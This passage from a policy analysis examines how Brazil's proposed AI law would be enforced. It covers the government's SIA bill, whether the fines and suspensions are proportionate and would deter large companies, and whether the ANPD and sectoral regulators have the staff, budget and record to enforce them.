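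A government bill could solve the problem. President Lula sent Congress PL 6237/2025, which would create the SIA (Baumert, *Brazilian president submits new AI governance framework to Congress*, 2025). It reached the Chamber on 8 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*). *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025), which proposes that the Brazilian Bar Institute study the bill, includes its full text. In their explanatory memorandum, the ministers call it "necessary and timely" for the executive to propose how it should organise itself, but they do not mention the constitutional objection.

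The government bill has no penalty article, so it would need PL 2338/2023 to supply the fines and suspensions. It would change who applies them in several ways:

- **A new council above the regulators.** Up to five ministers and the head of the ANPD would set guidelines for all the regulators, including on how to coordinate their powers. The council would not decide individual cases, but its guidelines would also govern when regulators could relax or waive duties.
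- **A wider residual role for the ANPD.** It could penalise in "economic and social" activities without a sectoral regulator. This might cover more public services, though perhaps not policing.
- **More work for sectoral regulators.** They would receive anonymous complaints and order audits in their own fields, which would fix the complaint problem in the bank example.
- **Broader joint investigations.** These would no longer be limited to high-risk systems.

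The bill still has no rule for deciding between two regulators that claim the same case. Passing the government bill as a separate law would be constitutionally safest, because the ANPD's powers would then clearly rest on a proposal from the President. If the Chamber merged the two bills, a company could still dispute the origin of particular clauses.

In May 2026, Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider the two bills together. There has been no known vote on the government bill since.

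## Are the penalties proportionate, and could Brazil's regulators enforce them?

The fines would be light for large companies and bearable for most small ones, but an open-ended suspension could ruin a firm with a single product. The ANPD has shown under the LGPD that it can quickly stop a large company's conduct and impose a large fine, but it finishes few cases, and the best-known ones did not depend on technical tests of an AI model.

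### Is the scheme too harsh?

FIEMG and Senator Jesus raised the problem of fines adding up under several laws, but the penalty article is also open to criticism when only one law applies.

One problem is that the bill sets the same maximum fine for every breach, whatever the risk of the system. The criteria on seriousness and harm should keep fines for minor breaches low, and the ANPD could sort infractions into classes, as it does under the LGPD, which answers most of the complaint that the penalties are too harsh. The single maximum is a bigger problem for the worst breaches, because no criterion can raise a fine above it.

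For small firms, the limit of 2% of revenue is the main constraint on fines. The LGPD has the same limit, which kept the ANPD's first fine small. In July 2023, the agency fined Telekall, a microenterprise, a total of R$14,400.

The limit does not reduce the cost of compliance, though. If an impact assessment cost R$150,000, a firm with R$10 million in revenue would spend 1.5% of its revenue on it, three-quarters of the maximum 2% fine for skipping it. The same expense would be negligible for a bank. One proposal at the Chamber's 2025 hearings was a compliance seal designed with small and medium-sized companies in mind (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025, *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*). The ANPD could also simplify the assessment for small firms, as it did with some LGPD duties in 2022.

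Suspension is harder to defend. A start-up earning R$2 million a month from one medical AI tool would face a maximum fine of R$480,000 for an infraction, but a six-week suspension would cost it about R$3 million in sales, and some hospitals might not return as customers. The start-up could argue for a partial suspension or go to court. But the regulator would not have to try a fine first, and the 2023 wording sets no maximum length for a suspension. The Chamber could largely fix this by setting a time limit and allowing renewal only while the danger lasted.

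The Senate text offers companies some protection during risk classification. Under article 16, which Data Privacy Brasil reproduces, a company that believed its system was not high-risk could petition the sectoral regulator. Regulators that classified new uses as high-risk would have to provide a transition period, consider companies' practical difficulties and avoid imposing excessive losses. These safeguards do not cover the choice of penalty after a breach.

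Much would also depend on how strictly regulators read vague duties. *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (Palhares, 2026) describes a recent LGPD case in which the ANPD charged a company partly because users needed several clicks to find the name of its data protection officer, although no rule sets a maximum number. The agency used to ask companies to correct such faults before considering a penalty, but Palhares, a partner at the law firm BMA, writes that it gave this company no such chance.

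The ANPD has been more patient elsewhere. It checked whether 56 public bodies and companies had appointed data protection officers and opened contact channels. By July 2026, 27 had fully complied and eight still had time to fix problems, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *Progress on ANPD’s enforcement agenda over eight years of LGPD* (2026). The agency referred only the other 21, which had not replied, for possible sanctions.

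The difference between the two cases is a good argument for the notice that Jesus's rejected amendment proposed for minor breaches. The ANPD could include such a notice in its procedural rules even if the Chamber left it out of the law.

### Is R$50 million enough to deter a large company?

A purely profit-seeking company would obey the law only if breaking it cost more, on average, than it earned:

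chance of a penalty × (fine + other losses) > gain from the breach

If the chance of a penalty were 20% and the only cost were a R$50 million fine, any breach worth more than R$10 million would still be profitable on average. Regulators would have to consider the advantage a company gained when setting the fine, but they could not exceed the ceiling. A company that made R$400 million from one infraction would keep R$350 million after paying the maximum fine, unless its victims won compensation.

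The cap is less restrictive than it looks, because it applies to each infraction. On 25 August 2026, ANPD (2026) announced a fine of R$153.7 million against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, for mishandling the data of children and adolescents. The fine came under the LGPD, which has the same per-infraction cap.

The ANPD found five infractions, and the way it counted them matters for the AI bill. TikTok has one feed for registered users and another that anyone can watch without an account. The agency counted both the lack of a legal basis for processing data and the failure to take preventive measures once per feed. The fifth infraction was a failure to demonstrate compliance across both feeds. ByteDance's breaches of three duties therefore counted as five infractions, with a theoretical maximum fine of R$250 million.

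Under the AI bill, a regulator that counted this way could fine a developer separately for each product in which it broke the same duty. The cap would then be less of an obstacle to deterrence, but small firms could also face several fines of up to 2% of revenue each.

Ávila (2026) argues in *Como a multa de R$ 14 mil à Telekall escalou* that LGPD penalties tend to turn a compliance issue into a problem for a company's cash flow and balance sheet. This is convincing for a medium-sized Brazilian company, but much less so for ByteDance, which could absorb even a R$250 million fine.

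Changes to the product may matter more than the fine, because a company pays a fine once but an advertising ban costs it money for as long as the ban lasts. ByteDance agreed to a compliance plan that would apply the strictest privacy settings to accounts of users under 16 and let only their guardians loosen them. TikTok would also have to stop all advertising in Brazil in the feed available without registration and limit use of that feed to 12 hours.

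The AI bill would allow similar commitments, as well as suspensions. These would probably influence a multinational more than the fine would, so the fine's low ceiling is a weakness but does not make the penalties ineffective. The low ceiling would matter much more if regulators were reluctant to restrict a popular system.

### The ANPD's new status and resources

The ANPD started in 2020 as part of the President's office, with 36 appointed posts and no permanent staff of its own. It gained administrative autonomy in 2022. A provisional measure turned it into a regulatory agency in September 2025, and Law 15.352 confirmed the change in February 2026. Its directors now serve five years instead of four, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026).

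In September 2025 the agency also took on a second large job, enforcing Law 15.211, which protects children online through rules on age checks, parental supervision, video games and advertising. Palhares reports that the agency began monitoring 37 companies in November 2025, before the law took effect, and later added app stores, operating systems and pornography sites. Enforcing the AI bill would be the agency's third job.

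The staff of Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, has grown quickly. The agency had 157 staff in 2025, according to Ortunho (2025), its president at the time, in *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*. By October 2026 it had 412, according to *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), a press article on the agency's six-year review.

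Few of the ANPD's staff have long-term posts. Other public bodies have lent it 188 of them, and 171 are on temporary contracts, which can last up to five years. If the AI bill became law in 2027, its penalties would start in 2029, and the temporary staff hired in 2026 would have to leave by 2031. The agency also has 200 new permanent posts for specialists, but it must fill them through a public competition.

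The ANPD's funding has been tighter, falling from R$38.1 million in 2022 to R$14.0 million in 2025. The government proposed about R$15.5 million for 2026, although Ortunho estimated that the agency needed R$24.7 million without expanding and R$39.0 million to expand. These figures leave out most salaries. According to its annual report, the ANPD has since received a larger budget for 2026, but the report does not give the amount.

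### What the ANPD has done under the LGPD

In 2023 and 2024, the ANPD sanctioned seven public bodies and one company, Telekall, according to TozziniFreire's *Relatório das decisões da Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD)*. The LGPD does not allow fines against public bodies, so the shortage of fines in those years is weak evidence that the agency is reluctant to impose them. The AI bill would exempt public bodies from fines too.

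Slow decisions are a more serious problem. The ANPD measures the time from a formal charge to the first decision, excluding the earlier investigation and any appeal to its board. This averaged 474 days in 2023 and 609 days in 2024, against a baseline of 288. The agency concluded no sanctioning cases in 2025.

According to Queiroz, the ANPD had opened 36 sanctioning cases and concluded eight by October 2026. The agency's annual report lists nine concluded cases, three in 2023 and six in 2024. On either count, roughly three-quarters of the cases were still open. At the 2024 pace, concluding the 28 open cases in Queiroz's count would take more than four and a half years.

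Many of the 36 cases should go faster than that, because 21 concern organisations that did not reply during the check on data protection officers. Those 21 probably also explain much of the recent surge in enforcement, which Palhares puts at 24 new sanctioning cases in the first seven months of 2026. But proving that an organisation ignored a letter takes far less work than proving that an AI system discriminates.

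The ANPD can act much faster when it wants to stop a practice. On 2 July 2024, less than a week after Meta's new privacy policy took effect, the agency ordered the company to stop using personal data in Brazil to train generative AI, and threatened a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. Meta paused some of its generative AI tools in the country and negotiated. On 30 August, the ANPD lifted the ban in return for a compliance plan with clearer notices and an easier way to opt out.

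Meta probably gave way more because of the legal and reputational risks of openly defying a regulator than because of the fines. The daily fines would have come to about R$3 million if it had disobeyed for the whole period.

In September 2025, after the order, Data Privacy Brasil argued that people still faced an insurmountable obstacle to keeping their data out of AI training. It said companies such as X, LinkedIn and Meta used the data by default, and that the ANPD had not done enough about several companies moving in the same direction. It wants the AI bill to include a specific right to object. The Meta case is therefore good evidence that the ANPD can interrupt a practice, but weaker evidence that it can change how an industry behaves.

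It is also unclear whether the agency can collect a very large fine. ByteDance had ten working days to appeal to the ANPD's board. According to Queiroz, the six-year review, published in November 2026, does not make clear whether the company has paid. The agency was still checking whether ByteDance had carried out the other measures, which include deleting unlawfully collected data.

### Could the ANPD write the rules and audit AI systems?

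The ANPD would need to write rules before it could penalise anyone under the AI bill, and it has also been slow to do this. It planned to publish two items from its regulatory agenda in 2025 but published neither. By October 2026 it had completed or closed two of the 19 items on its 2025-2026 agenda, according to Queiroz, and its AI rules were among those still pending. The two-year preparation period in the December draft could therefore easily be too short, especially since the bill also requires rules on impact assessments and incident reports.

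The ANPD has experience investigating organisations that use AI. It carried out 27 inspection activities on facial recognition under its plan for 2024 and 2025. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar* that the agency's investigation of facial recognition in Paraná's state schools found five irregularities, including an inadequate legal basis, a failure to demonstrate that the systems were secure and a lack of proof that they brought any benefit. The ANPD also found that the state education department had obstructed its work.

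Investigators can establish most of these faults by asking for documents and judging the answers. The same method would work for many duties in the AI bill, such as carrying out an impact assessment or reporting an incident. But to show that a bank's credit-scoring model was biased, auditors would also need access to the model and suitable test data. They would need to compare its results for different groups of applicants and work out whether a legitimate factor, such as income, explained any difference. The TikTok and Paraná cases provide little evidence that the ANPD could do this.

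The agency is trying to build these skills. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that it is setting up an AI centre to provide equipment and specialist training. Its pilot sandbox, run with the United Nations Development Programme and the University of São Paulo, has selected three start-ups to test AI products. The pilot should give staff some practical experience, although a start-up that volunteers for a sandbox is much easier to examine than a large company contesting a fine.

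Recruitment will be difficult. In December 2026, the ANPD opened the job of leading its security incident investigations to private-sector candidates. The salary is R$14,419.69 a month, about half of what a comparable manager earns in a company, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026). Experienced AI auditors would probably be at least as hard to attract.

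Outside help could fill part of the gap. Article 49 of the Senate text would let the ANPD order an audit instead of conducting one, and accredit institutions to examine data for audits. A university laboratory could then test the bank's model. The ANPD would still need enough experts to challenge the results, and article 49 does not specify who would choose and pay the auditor. If the bank did both, the auditor would have a reason to be lenient.

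### The sectoral regulators

Sectoral regulators would handle many of the most important cases, and some have far more money than the ANPD. Ortunho compared the government's budget proposals for 2026:

| Regulator | Field | Running costs | Specific programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatel | Telecommunications | R$205.1 million | R$70.9 million | R$276.0 million |
| Anvisa | Health products | R$145.8 million | R$85.5 million | R$231.3 million |
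| ANS | Private health insurance | R$34.7 million | R$87.6 million | R$122.3 million |
| ANPD | Data protection | R$15.5 million | None | R$15.5 million |

Anvisa's total is about 15 times the ANPD's. The comparison is only a rough guide to capacity, because Anvisa also oversees medicines and much else, and the figures do not show how many of its staff could test an AI model. Its knowledge of medicine would still be a major advantage. An engineer can measure how often a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, but deciding whether that error rate is acceptable takes medical expertise.

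The ANPD already has technical cooperation with ANS and Cade. It has also assessed possible joint work with the Central Bank and Anatel, but the bank example would require a joint investigation, which goes much further than an assessment.

The Chamber's hearings left open whether to strengthen the system by creating a new regulator or by reinforcing the ANPD and Anatel, according to Rodrigues and colleagues. At the August 2025 session on governance, 57.1% of the speakers came from government and none from the technical and scientific community, so the deputies heard no independent technical experts that day on what enforcement would require.

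A new regulator would have to start slowly, as the ANPD did, with borrowed staff and no rules of its own. Strengthening the ANPD looks like the better choice, particularly if its AI centre could lend auditors to other regulators that cannot justify a full team. Data Privacy Brasil also proposes that sectoral regulators publish annual reports on their work. These reports would cost little and would soon show whether a regulator was using its powers over AI.
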